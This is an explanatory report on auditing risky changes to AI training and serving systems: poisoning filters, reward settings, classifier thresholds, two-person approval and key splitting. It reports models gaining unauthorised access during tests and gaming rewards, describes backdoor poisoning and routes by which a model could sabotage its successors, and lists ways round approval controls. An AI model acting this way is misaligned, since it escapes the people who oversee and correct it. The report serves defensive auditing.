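# Auditing high-consequence changes to AI training and deployment infrastructure

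## Which changes to an AI system are dangerous, and what does auditing them mean?

Auditing high-consequence changes to an AI system means checking, from records and other evidence, who changed the system, what they changed, and whether they had the authority and knowledge to do so. A change is *high-consequence* if it could cause serious harm when it is wrong or malicious. It may affect the model's weights (the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), its training data, the surrounding code, a setting, or the list of people with access. Software engineers manage such changes through a procedure called *change management*, in which someone requests a change, others assess, approve and test it, and the company rolls it out and reverses it if it goes wrong. The resulting *change record* lists what changed, who changed it, when and why they did so, and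 who approved it.

Most edits to an AI system matter little. The trouble is that the few dangerous ones can look exactly like the rest.

### From data to product

A large language model passes through roughly seven stages on its way from raw text to product, and each has its own dangerous edit.

The developer begins by collecting data, much of it from the public web, and filtering it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a new routing rule in the collection software can change the make-up of a training set even if the sources and training code stay the same. The worst edit at this stage weakens the filter that removes poisoned documents, which an attacker has planted to teach the model a hidden behaviour. Hardly anyone would notice, because the data runs to trillions of tokens (word fragments) and nobody reads it.

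Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, estimate how much poisoned training data an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. Anthropic researchers had found that 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, could do this in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poisoned data, the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that is still only about three in every million. The estimate assumes that the number of documents stays near 250 for models hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments, which may not hold. But even if the attacker needed ten times as much, the poisoned data would make up only about 30 in every million tokens.

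Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. An intruder could wreck the run by adding random noise to the weights, but this is about the most visible kind of sabotage. Developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights, throughout training and log the model's prediction error at each one, so the damage would appear as a sudden jump in the error curve, which engineers already watch.

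Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and a program scores the attempts. A task scored this way is called an *RL environment*. The dangerous edit here is to the scoring code. Although the edited line is easy to read, almost nobody can tell from it what the model will learn.

The developer then evaluates the candidate model, sometimes in a sealed environment with the model's safeguards removed. The dangerous change is one that leaves this environment connected to outside systems. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration itself. The open connection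 was easy to miss, and Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI had disclosed an escape of its own.

An attacker can replace stored weights with a poisoned file. Anyone can detect the swap by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash of the approved file, but the swap is invisible without that check. At release, whoever chooses which checkpoint to deploy could promote a version that never passed its tests. A traffic rule can have the same effect less visibly, by sending users to a different version without changing any model file. Only a record of which version answered each request would expose this.

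The last stage is serving, when the model answers the public. Here the *system prompt* and the *safety classifiers* deserve as much care as the weights. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user message. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block or flag them. One setting can turn off a classifier. Ordinary users notice nothing when this happens, which helps explain how Anthropic could run contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts.

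### Why reading the edit is not enough

An engineer who reviews a change to ordinary software looks at a "diff", which shows the old lines beside the new ones, and works out what the program will now do. Cesarano and Monperrus call an AI system's scripts, prompts and deployment files "symbolic" because people can infer their behaviour by reading them. They call checkpoints "trained", and people can't infer how a checkpoint will behave by reading its few billion numbers. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) notes that a new model version changes behaviour on every input at once and offers no line-by-line comparison. A business that rents its model from a provider may not even learn that the weights have changed. Changes to AI systems may not arrive as the separate, datable events that change management assumes.

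The division is not entirely clean. A reward setting is symbolic, a line of text that anyone can read, but it takes effect through training and becomes learned behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later, the company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". When staff compared outputs on the same tasks, the reward scored those with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The developers had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but the habit spread to other answers.

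Employees and users noticed an odd word, but no test had failed and no alarm had pointed to a particular change. If the reward had taught the model a subtler habit, such as a slight reluctance to admit uncertainty, it is hard to see who would have noticed, or when.

### Modification as well as theft

Banerjee and Aarne argue that unauthorised modification of AI systems deserves as much attention as theft of model weights, which has been the focus of public discussion. They use the standard division of information security into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and systems free of tampering) and availability (keeping the service running). Market incentives protect availability, since outages cost money. The research organisation RAND has a detailed framework for confidentiality, but Banerjee and Aarne write that no equivalent exists for the integrity of AI systems.

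In the fictional scenario that motivates the work, AI agents write nearly all new code by 2028, and a foreign intelligence service poisons the training data of one popular agent so that it plants subtle flaws in American software. The sabotage goes undiscovered for nine months, and by then nobody can tell which code is sound. Unlike theft, which yields one copy of a model, sabotage can affect everything the model goes on to produce.

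The recorded attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite is small. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and the researcher could then bypass the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne judge that the worst case, a model that schemes on an attacker's behalf without any trigger, is beyond the models of early 2026, and that ordinary criminals would make little money from such attacks. So the argument about hostile states is mostly a forecast. But the conclusion does not depend on it, because honest mistakes already alter models in ways nobody approved, and defences against theft do little about them. Anthropic, for example, now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, which makes it harder to steal weights but does nothing about a bad edit that stays inside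 the clusters.

### Where bad changes come from

*Preventive controls*, such as a locked file, stop a bad change before it takes effect. *Detective controls*, such as a log that somebody reads, reveal it afterwards. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), tells managers to prioritize preventive controls where they have the choice. AI developers have good reason to do the same, but where nobody can foresee the effect of an edit, prevention is less effective and developers have to rely more on detection.

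The right control depends on who or what is behind the change. In the table below, *two-person approval* is a system-enforced rule that a second authorised person must agree to a change. A *staged rollout* releases a change to a small share of machines or users first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong.

| Source of the bad change | Controls it can defeat | Controls that still have a chance |
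|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Access limits and signatures; approval by a colleague with the same blind spot | Tests, staged rollout, a quick way back |
| Insider acting in bad faith | Access limits; tests whose contents the insider knows; logs the insider can edit | Two-person approval; logs that someone else holds |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Passwords; any check that trusts the stolen account | Approval from a second, separate account; alerts on unusual activity |
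| AI agent acting beyond its task | Human review, by sheer volume; tests that the agent recognises as tests | Narrow permissions; blocks that act before the agent does; approvals it cannot grant itself |

Insiders are a practical concern. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) also reports ByteDance's claim that its official projects were unaffected. Senior insiders are even harder to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives often hold override rights over security controls and can pass off unusual access as business need, which weakens the defences in both the middle and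 right-hand columns.

Early in 2026, outside attackers got into the automated system that builds and publishes LiteLLM, a software package that many AI applications use, and released a version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that digital signatures don't help here because the legitimate build system produced the malicious version, so the signature was valid.

The AI agent is the newest and least settled entry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. According to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026), the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to act in ways users had not asked for. This behaviour does not amount to a model altering its own successor,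 but Anthropic takes that possibility seriously enough to analyse it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, lists the eight routes in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. They include inserting hidden code flaws that would help future misaligned models and poisoning those models' training data. To the company, both would look like ordinary changes.

### The four questions of a change audit

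Whatever the source, an auditor who examines a change has four things to find out:

1. What changed?
2. Who was entitled to change it?
3. Did the system run what the approver approved?
4. Did anyone competent look?

The change record should show what changed, and the company's list of permissions should show who was entitled to act. To check that the running system matches what was approved, an auditor needs *provenance*, the recorded history of the inputs, steps and people that produced a model, and preferably an *attestation*, a signed statement about how something was built or what a machine is running. Competent attention is harder to audit, because a record can prove that a person clicked "approve" but not that the person understood the change.

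Auditing a change in this way means examining how a model came to behave as it does, which can be done before the model has caused any harm. Many companies also use "auditing" to mean testing what the finished model does, but neither practice replaces the other. After the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks on the finished models had not warned it of such severe misalignment. Backdoors are even harder to detect through testing because they stay dormant until their trigger appears, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that behavioural tests alone will find them.

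A change audit can miss problems. OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't suggest that anyone broke a rule, so an audit could have passed the reward on all four counts. When Pliny's text entered DeepSeek's training data, no employee had to edit anything, so an auditor with a complete list of internal changes would have found nothing wrong.

### A one-line edit on a Friday

Suppose a company trains a model with a reward that adds two scores. Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tone runs from 0 to 1, and the company multiplies it by a weight of 0.2. A correct but blunt answer, with a tone score of 0.2, earns 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04. A wrong answer that flatters the user, with a tone score of 0.9, earns 0.18.

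Users complain that the model is curt, so an engineer means to raise the weight to 0.3. On Friday evening the engineer types 2.0 by mistake and merges the edit into the main code. The flattering, wrong answer now earns a higher reward (1.8) than the blunt, correct one (1.4). Two weeks later, a colleague trying out the model notices that it agrees with whatever she tells it.

*What changed?* The diff shows that the value went from 0.2 to 2.0, but when the change took effect is harder to establish. The training job reads its settings only when it restarts, which it did on Saturday morning, so the auditor needs the job's own log to learn which checkpoints the edit affected. *Who was entitled to change it?* The engineer belongs to the reward team and may edit that file. However, the evidence shows only that the engineer's account made the edit, and someone who had stolen the password would have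 left the same trace. Permission to edit a file is also different from permission to alter a live training run, and the company may never have drawn that distinction.

*Did the system run what the approver approved?* In this case it did. The auditor compares the settings in the job's log with the approved edit and finds 2.0 in both. If someone had typed the new weight directly into the command that starts the job, the approved file would still contain 0.2, and only the log would show the difference. The auditor could not check this by repeating the training, because two runs of the same procedure produce different model weights.

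*Did anyone competent review the change?* The system required two-person approval. An engineer who works on serving and was on the way out approved the request forty seconds after it was made. The audit therefore finds that the paperwork is complete but nobody reviewed the change. Anthropic describes a related real failure, in which its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments and human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false alarms.

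The example is invented, but it has a close precedent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code cleanup that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the penalty for straying from natural language, so the model stayed fluent while it learned to produce the worst output it could find. This was easy to notice once somebody read a sample, whereas a model that has become slightly too agreeable looks like an improvement.

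Correcting the number takes a minute, but undoing its effects means returning to a checkpoint from before Saturday and repeating two weeks of training. Anthropic rolled back a model in this way in February 2026, discarding three days of training after the model had begun to game its rewards. The company in the example would also have to trace the flattering answers its model gave during those two weeks, since they may have been used to train other models, and it can do that only if somebody kept a record. OpenAI found mentions of goblins in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew what was causing them.

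## How are risky changes approved and rolled out, and does the procedure prevent failures?

The Friday edit to the reward weight had a requester, an approver and a complete record, and it still went wrong. Banks and software companies have used procedures like this for decades, and a few of their accidents are unusually well documented. These accidents give a fair idea of which steps stop a bad change.

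### The change management cycle

Suppose an AI company finds that a safety classifier blocks too many harmless chemistry questions. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. An engineer proposes raising the threshold to 0.7.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a standard guide to what should happen next. It is a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls that cover changes are in its configuration management family and have labels such as CM-3.

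The engineer first files a request with the old value, the new value and the reason. Someone then assigns a risk class, which determines how much scrutiny the change receives. The first step in CM-3, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, is for each organisation to decide which types of change it will control. An auditor should read that list before anything else. If the list includes model code but omits classifier thresholds, a threshold change could skip every later step.

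The next steps are *review* and *testing*. Under CM-4, people with the necessary skills analyse the effects of a change before anyone makes it. In this example, they would need to know what kind of message scores between 0.5 and 0.7. NIST also describes testing changes in a separate environment, where staff look for flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility and deliberate malice. A tester could replay last month's messages and count the dangerous ones that the new threshold lets through.

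*Approval* is the formal decision to go ahead with a change. It may come from a colleague, a manager or a *change advisory board*, a committee that reviews proposed changes. NIST's control CM-5 restricts who can make changes and includes a stricter option, "dual authorization", which requires approval from two people.

The *staged rollout* might start with 1% of traffic, which engineers call the "canary", then expand to 10% and finally to everyone. *Monitoring* compares the canary with the rest of the traffic. After a change, CM-4 also has staff verify that the affected controls still work. If they don't, *reversal* (or "rollback") restores the old value.

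A *later review* examines how the change went. Release 5.2.0 of NIST's catalogue focuses on software updates and patches, and adds a control to this step under which an organisation finds out why an update failed and carries out a plan to fix the cause (NIST, 2025).

Some changes can't wait for normal approval, so companies keep *emergency access*, a route that skips that approval in a crisis and should leave a record for later review. NIST's definition of change control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, explicitly includes unscheduled and unauthorised changes.

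NIST SP 800-53 leaves many details to each organisation, including how long to keep change records, how often to review logs and which components need dual authorisation. One company could keep records for ten years and another for a month, and both could claim to follow the standard. An auditor can therefore learn little from a claim of compliance without seeing what the company chose.

### What an auditor samples

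Each step should leave evidence behind.

| Step | Evidence | What should worry an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Request and risk class | The request; the list of controlled change types | A "low risk" label on a change to a safety control |
| Review and testing | The impact analysis; dated test results | Results dated after the release |
| Approval | The approver's name, role and time of approval | Approval within seconds; an approver from an unrelated team |
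| Staged rollout | An installation log for every machine | Machines missing from the log |
| Monitoring and reversal | Alerts and the replies to them; rollback tests | Alerts that nobody answered |
| Later review | The incident report and its list of fixes | Fixes still open months later |

NIST wants each log entry to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. The reason for a change and the name of its approver are usually in a separate change record, so the auditor has to match each log entry to its change record.

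Auditors who sample only from change requests will miss changes that nobody requested. They also need to start with what is installed and look for the request behind it. The assessor's checklist in *CM* (configuration management) therefore includes installation and upgrade records as well as change control records, and interviews with system administrators.

*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, applies the same idea to AI. The auditor obtains a complete inventory of the models that the company developed or modified during the period and checks it against training-job logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines before drawing a sample. For the sampled models, the auditor should obtain evidence of testing before release and verify that the company signs its weights and checkpoints and tracks their versions.

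Random sampling often misses rare violations. Suppose a company made 1,000 changes in a year and ten of them bypassed approval. An auditor who picks 25 at random has about a 22% chance of finding any of the ten, and would have to pick about 260 to raise that chance to 95%. It makes more sense to examine every high-consequence change and sample the rest, provided the company assigned the risk classes honestly.

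### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because a software update had reached only seven of its eight servers. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

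The update was for Knight's order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded. Without that count, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete, but Knight did not retest it.

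The new code reused a flag, an on-off setting attached to each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight intended to delete Power Peg, which would have made reusing the flag safe. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept trading with no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order.

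Staff then tried to reverse the change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because orders still arrived with the flag and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

The SEC found that Knight's router had no adequate check to stop erroneous orders just before they went out, such as comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it. Knight also had no automatic way to stop trading when its total exposure passed a limit. One account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The main risk screen didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation, required by a written procedure, could have found the missed server and prevented the incident. It thought that monitoring the emails could have done the same, and that a retest in 2005 could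 have exposed the fault in Power Peg.

A careful check by a second technician would have caught this mistake, but comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have caught the problem whatever its cause, including sabotage. NIST's CM-7 also suggests removing unused software, and Power Peg had been left on live servers for nine years.

Knight installed the new code over several days, as in a staged rollout, but this gave little protection because the trading programme that used the code was not due to open until 1 August. Before then, nobody could see how the servers would handle the programme's orders, and a staged rollout only helps if people can watch the change while it is active.

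Knight's compliance staff had also reviewed its controls, listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked, but they had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data by mistake, and it fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The chief executive then certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule, but did not certify that it complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under that rule.

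### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on a Friday, it released an update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

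CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program went through extensive tests and then a staged rollout, first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, "Rapid Response Content", consisted of small files describing suspicious behaviour for the installed program to look for. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data and used them to respond quickly to new threats. The files went out after an automatic check, without a staged rollout, and customers could not choose when to install them.

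CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature released that February. The feature's definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This mismatch caused no trouble as long as the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not need to look up a 21st value. The automated tests all had a wildcard there, as did the four files of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April.

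On 19 July a new file required a specific value in the 21st field. The program's list had no 21st value, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed. Because it ran inside the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. The automatic checker had passed the file because the file and the definition both had 21 fields, but nobody had tested the file in the program that would read it.

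CrowdStrike said it was confident in the release because of the tests in March, its trust in the checker and the success of the earlier files. None of the three had ever tested the 21st field with the values the program actually supplied.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did not restore those that had already crashed, and it was ten days before the company could report that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. A staged rollout would have helped far more than a fast reversal. If the first stage had covered 0.1% of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period between them, and lets customers control when they receive the files.

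A crash is the easiest kind of failure for a staged rollout to catch. Suppose instead that 5% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user and a new setting raises this to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the company must score about 31,000 answers from each version. A popular chatbot produces that many quickly, but the company must first think to measure flattery.

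### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook had a tool that was supposed to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping one that disconnected all the company's data centres (Facebook, 2021). An engineer had issued the command during routine maintenance to measure spare capacity on the company's internal network. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a reliability engineer at the company (Richard, 2022).

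When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a company spokesman had nothing to add to the published account. So outsiders don't know what the bug was, or whether anyone had tested the tool with a command it should block. An auditor can ask for that test, which takes little effort. Someone submits a harmless change that breaks the rule and checks whether the tool blocks it.

Reversing the command was slow because it had also cut off engineers' normal access to the data centres, the back-up network and many of their diagnostic tools. They had to travel to the buildings, where measures against intruders delayed them further. Facebook thought better everyday security justified the slower recovery. The company's regular drills, in which it takes a data centre or a whole region offline, did help staff restart services without overloading the power supply. But it had never rehearsed the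 loss of the entire internal network.

All three accidents are famous because the controls failed. People rarely publish a report on a change they stopped in testing, so we need data on many changes, not just cases like these, to learn how often a control works.

### Do approval boards reduce failures?

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme on software delivery, has probably done the most to collect such data. It surveys software workers about their teams' practices and performance. The main measures of performance are how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases changes, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and its *change fail rate*, the share of changes that cause a failure. The researchers look for correlations between these measures and the teams' practices.

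An earlier round of this research appeared in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. According to the reading notes in *Chapter 7*, it compared four arrangements, including outside approval of every change, approval of high-risk changes only, and peer review. Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, fewer releases and slower recovery, but not with the change fail rate. Sysdesign-wiki, an online engineering reference, quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

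The 2019 survey also found that the best teams were both fast and stable (DORA, 2019), which counts against the idea that changes must be slow to be safe. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team harmed delivery performance, and found no evidence that it was associated with a lower change fail rate. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to release changes in large batches, which affect the live system more and probably carry more risk.

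The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, reviewed about a million changes at several firms. *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (sysdesign-wiki, 2023) quotes the regulator's finding that review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none in 2019. The quoted passage also reports that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates.

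But these figures don't establish that boards are "worse than nothing". The survey shows only a correlation, and a firm may well create a board because its changes kept failing. Firms with boards may also run older or more complicated systems. Respondents report their own results, and people who resent a board may judge its effects harshly. The figure of 2.6 is also easy to misread, because speed counts towards performance, so a team can be a low performer mainly because it is slow.

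A board that approves everything may still filter out risk, because engineers who expect its questions may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. sysdesign-wiki argues that such a board cannot be filtering out risk, but a high approval rate alone does not show this. Testing whether boards improve proposals in advance would require comparing those that engineers prepare when they expect a board review with those they prepare when they don't.

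Defenders of formal approval also argue, with good reason for high-consequence changes, that the change fail rate counts failures without weighing their severity. A broken button and Knight's $460 million loss each count as one failure, so a board that prevented a single disaster in ten years would barely change the rate. Regulators in many industries also require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. DORA acknowledges this requirement but objects to the heavyweight processes firms have traditionally used to meet it. Formal approval also discourages undocumented changes, which are the hardest for an auditor to find.

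Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing updates, found that when outside approval is compulsory, work flows more smoothly through approval chains that include the team's own manager than through a single outside step that leaves the manager out. One suggested reason is that other departments trust requests the manager has already checked. We can infer little from this finding about how many bad changes get through.

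On balance, the evidence gives a company little reason to expect a board of outsiders to catch technical faults in a short meeting. But it doesn't show that a competent second reviewer is useless, and it doesn't separate the rare changes that could cause a disaster from other changes. The three accidents suggest that a company would gain more from checking what is actually running, rolling out changes in stages and stopping automatically when something goes wrong.

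### Settings and data files

A reused flag, a data file and a maintenance command set off the three accidents. Companies often review such items less strictly than program code because the items change frequently and people see them as adjustments to a program that has already passed its tests. But those tests covered only the settings that the testers tried. CrowdStrike's program had run without trouble for months before a change to one field in one file made it fail.

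Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-3(2) Testing, Validation, and Documentation of Changes* reproduces NIST's guidance on testing, which applies to configuration settings as well as to hardware and software. Under NIST's CM-6 control, organisations should also document their approved settings, approve any departures from them and monitor changes.

AI developers have particular reason to follow this advice because system prompts, classifier thresholds and reward weights are all settings. A change's risk class should depend on the worst harm it could plausibly cause, regardless of the kind of file it is in. Raising the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as rewriting its software.

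Staged rollout can delay urgent fixes. If users discover a way around a safety classifier, the company wants to close the gap within hours, much as CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. An urgent change that tightens security can go through shorter stages instead of skipping them. CrowdStrike's file was also meant to improve security, and even half an hour on a small share of machines would probably have exposed the fault.

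Companies also have to test a file on the system that will read it. CrowdStrike's checker compared its file with a written definition, and a company makes the same mistake if it checks only whether a system prompt is well formed, without running it with the model and classifiers that will be live when it is deployed. Rollbacks need the same testing. Knight went back to an older version that was no longer safe with the orders it was receiving, and last month's system prompt may be just as unsafe with this month's model.

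## How can a critical change be made impossible for one person alone?

One technician missed a server at Knight Capital, and one engineer's command took Facebook offline. Neither meant harm, but someone who did could have used the same access. To rule this out, a company has to build its systems so that no one can complete a critical change alone, however senior or trusted they are. A written policy is not enough, because the person it is meant to restrain can ignore it.

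### Two-person approval as a system rule

Accountants have long practised *separation of duties*, under which the clerk who approves a payment doesn't also sign the cheque. A change to an AI system involves three such duties: requesting it, approving it and carrying it out. The last is best automated. For example, an engineer asks to raise a classifier's threshold, a colleague approves, and a deployment program checks for the approval before making the change. The program should be the only account that can write to the live settings, because an engineer who can log in to the server and edit the settings file by hand can bypass approval. An auditor should therefore list every account that can write to the file and find out which can avoid the approval step.

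NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, covers separation of duties in control AC-5. It offers dual authorisation as an optional addition to CM-5 for changes, to AC-3 for whichever commands an organisation chooses, and to other controls for deleting logs and backups. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to consider cases where safety depends on an immediate response. None of NIST's three ready-made sets of controls includes dual authorisation, so a company can meet even the strictest set, the one for high-impact systems, without any system that enforces a second person's consent.

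The approval also has to identify exactly what the approver saw. Suppose an engineer's colleague tests a new checkpoint and approves "release 12". That evening the engineer puts a different file in the release 12 folder. The approval is still on record, so the wrong model goes live. To prevent this, the approval should contain the file's hash, which changes if even one of the billions of numbers in the file changes. The deployment program should load only a file whose hash matches the approved one.

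Approval of an AI system should cover a separate hash for each of the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and their settings, and the serving code. If an approver agreed to a model with a strict safety classifier in front of it, a hash of the weights alone would still match after someone turned the classifier off.

Approvals should also expire. If a reviewer approves a checkpoint in March and testers find a dangerous flaw in it in May, someone could still use the unused approval to deploy it in June. If an approval lasts two days and can be used only once, someone has to review the checkpoint again before any later deployment.

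### Ways around the second person

The easiest way around a two-person rule is to switch it off. An administrator of the system that enforces it can often disable the rule, make the change and restore the rule within a minute. Changes to the rule's own settings, such as the list of approvers, therefore have to require two people as well. It helps if the administrators belong to a different team from the engineers whose changes they control, and if every edit to the rule sends an alert to someone outside both teams.

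A system that requires two accounts to approve a change can still let one person make it alone, because one person may control both accounts. This can happen through shared passwords or the automated accounts that run scheduled jobs, and AI agents make it more common. If an engineer's agent writes a change under its own account and the engineer approves it, the record shows a separate author and approver, but only one person was involved. The sensible rule is to treat an agent's request as coming from whoever started the agent, and to require approval from someone else.

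The approver also has to be free to refuse. An engineer whose boss asks for approval at six o'clock on a Friday will probably give it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an extreme case, executives with override rights, because everyone who might approve their requests works for them. Studies of double-checking give reason to doubt that even a willing and independent approver will look closely.

Emergency access is the hardest weakness to remove because companies need it. Facebook's engineers spent hours getting back into their data centres, and a company whose chatbot has started giving out instructions for making weapons can't wait until an approver is awake. But an attacker can also use a route that skips approval. The usual compromise is to let one person use it, alert others at once and cut off the access after an hour or so. The next day somebody else reviews the log, which is of little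 use if the person who had the access can edit it.

A company can narrow the emergency route further by letting one person use it only to shut a model down or restore the last approved combination of weights, prompt and classifiers. Loading anything new would still require two people, even in a crisis. Auditors should also count how often people use the route, because if engineers declare an emergency every other day, it has become the normal way to make changes.

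Some failures involve no such ingenuity. In 2025 the AI company xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

### Splitting a key

Two-person approval relies on software to count the approvers. Cryptography can instead enforce a similar rule by dividing a secret key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

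Suppose the secret is 42 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a line that equals 42 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 42 + 5*x*, and gives each holder one point on it. The first holder gets 47, the second 52 and the third 57. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find its value at *x* = 0, which is 42. One holder alone can't do this, because lines through a single point can have any value at *x* = 0. To require three holders, the dealer uses a curve with an *x*² term, which takes three points to fix. Practical versions do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that fewer shares than required reveal nothing about the secret.

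A higher *k* makes it harder for corrupt holders to reach the threshold, but more likely that too few holders will turn up. The table below assumes seven holders, each with an 80% chance of turning up and, purely for illustration, a 1% chance of being corrupt.

| Holders needed | Smallest groups that could collude | Chance that enough turn up | Chance that enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 7 | 99.999% | 1 in 15 |
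| 2 of 7 | 21 | 99.96% | 1 in 490 |
| 3 of 7 | 35 | 99.5% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 21 | 85% | 1 in 480 million |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 21% | 1 in 100 trillion |

If a critical change needs approval from any three of seven people, 35 different trios could collude to make it. If each person is independently available 80% of the time, fewer than three will be available only about 0.5% of the time, so the rule would rarely delay work. Requiring all seven would stop work about four times out of five.

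These figures hold only if the holders act independently. Seven holders who work for one employer may all obey the same instruction, and if they have to fly, a disruption to flights may keep them all away in the same week. Splitting a key also stops protecting it once someone reassembles it on an ordinary computer, because anyone who controls that computer can copy the whole key. The operators of the internet's most important signing key have had to deal with all of these problems.

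### Guarding the internet's root key

When someone types a web address, servers called resolvers use the domain name system (DNS) to find the numerical address of the right computer. A forged reply could send the person to a false site. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that resolvers can reject forgeries. Signatures at each level of the system authenticate the keys of the level below, starting from the root zone at the top. Resolvers everywhere store the public half of one key, the root *key signing key*. Anyone who obtained the private half could give forged replies a valid signature.

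The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit organisation ICANN, holds the private half. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, it is used only about four times a year, when people gather for a ceremony to sign a set of lesser keys with it. Those keys then sign the root zone for the next three months.

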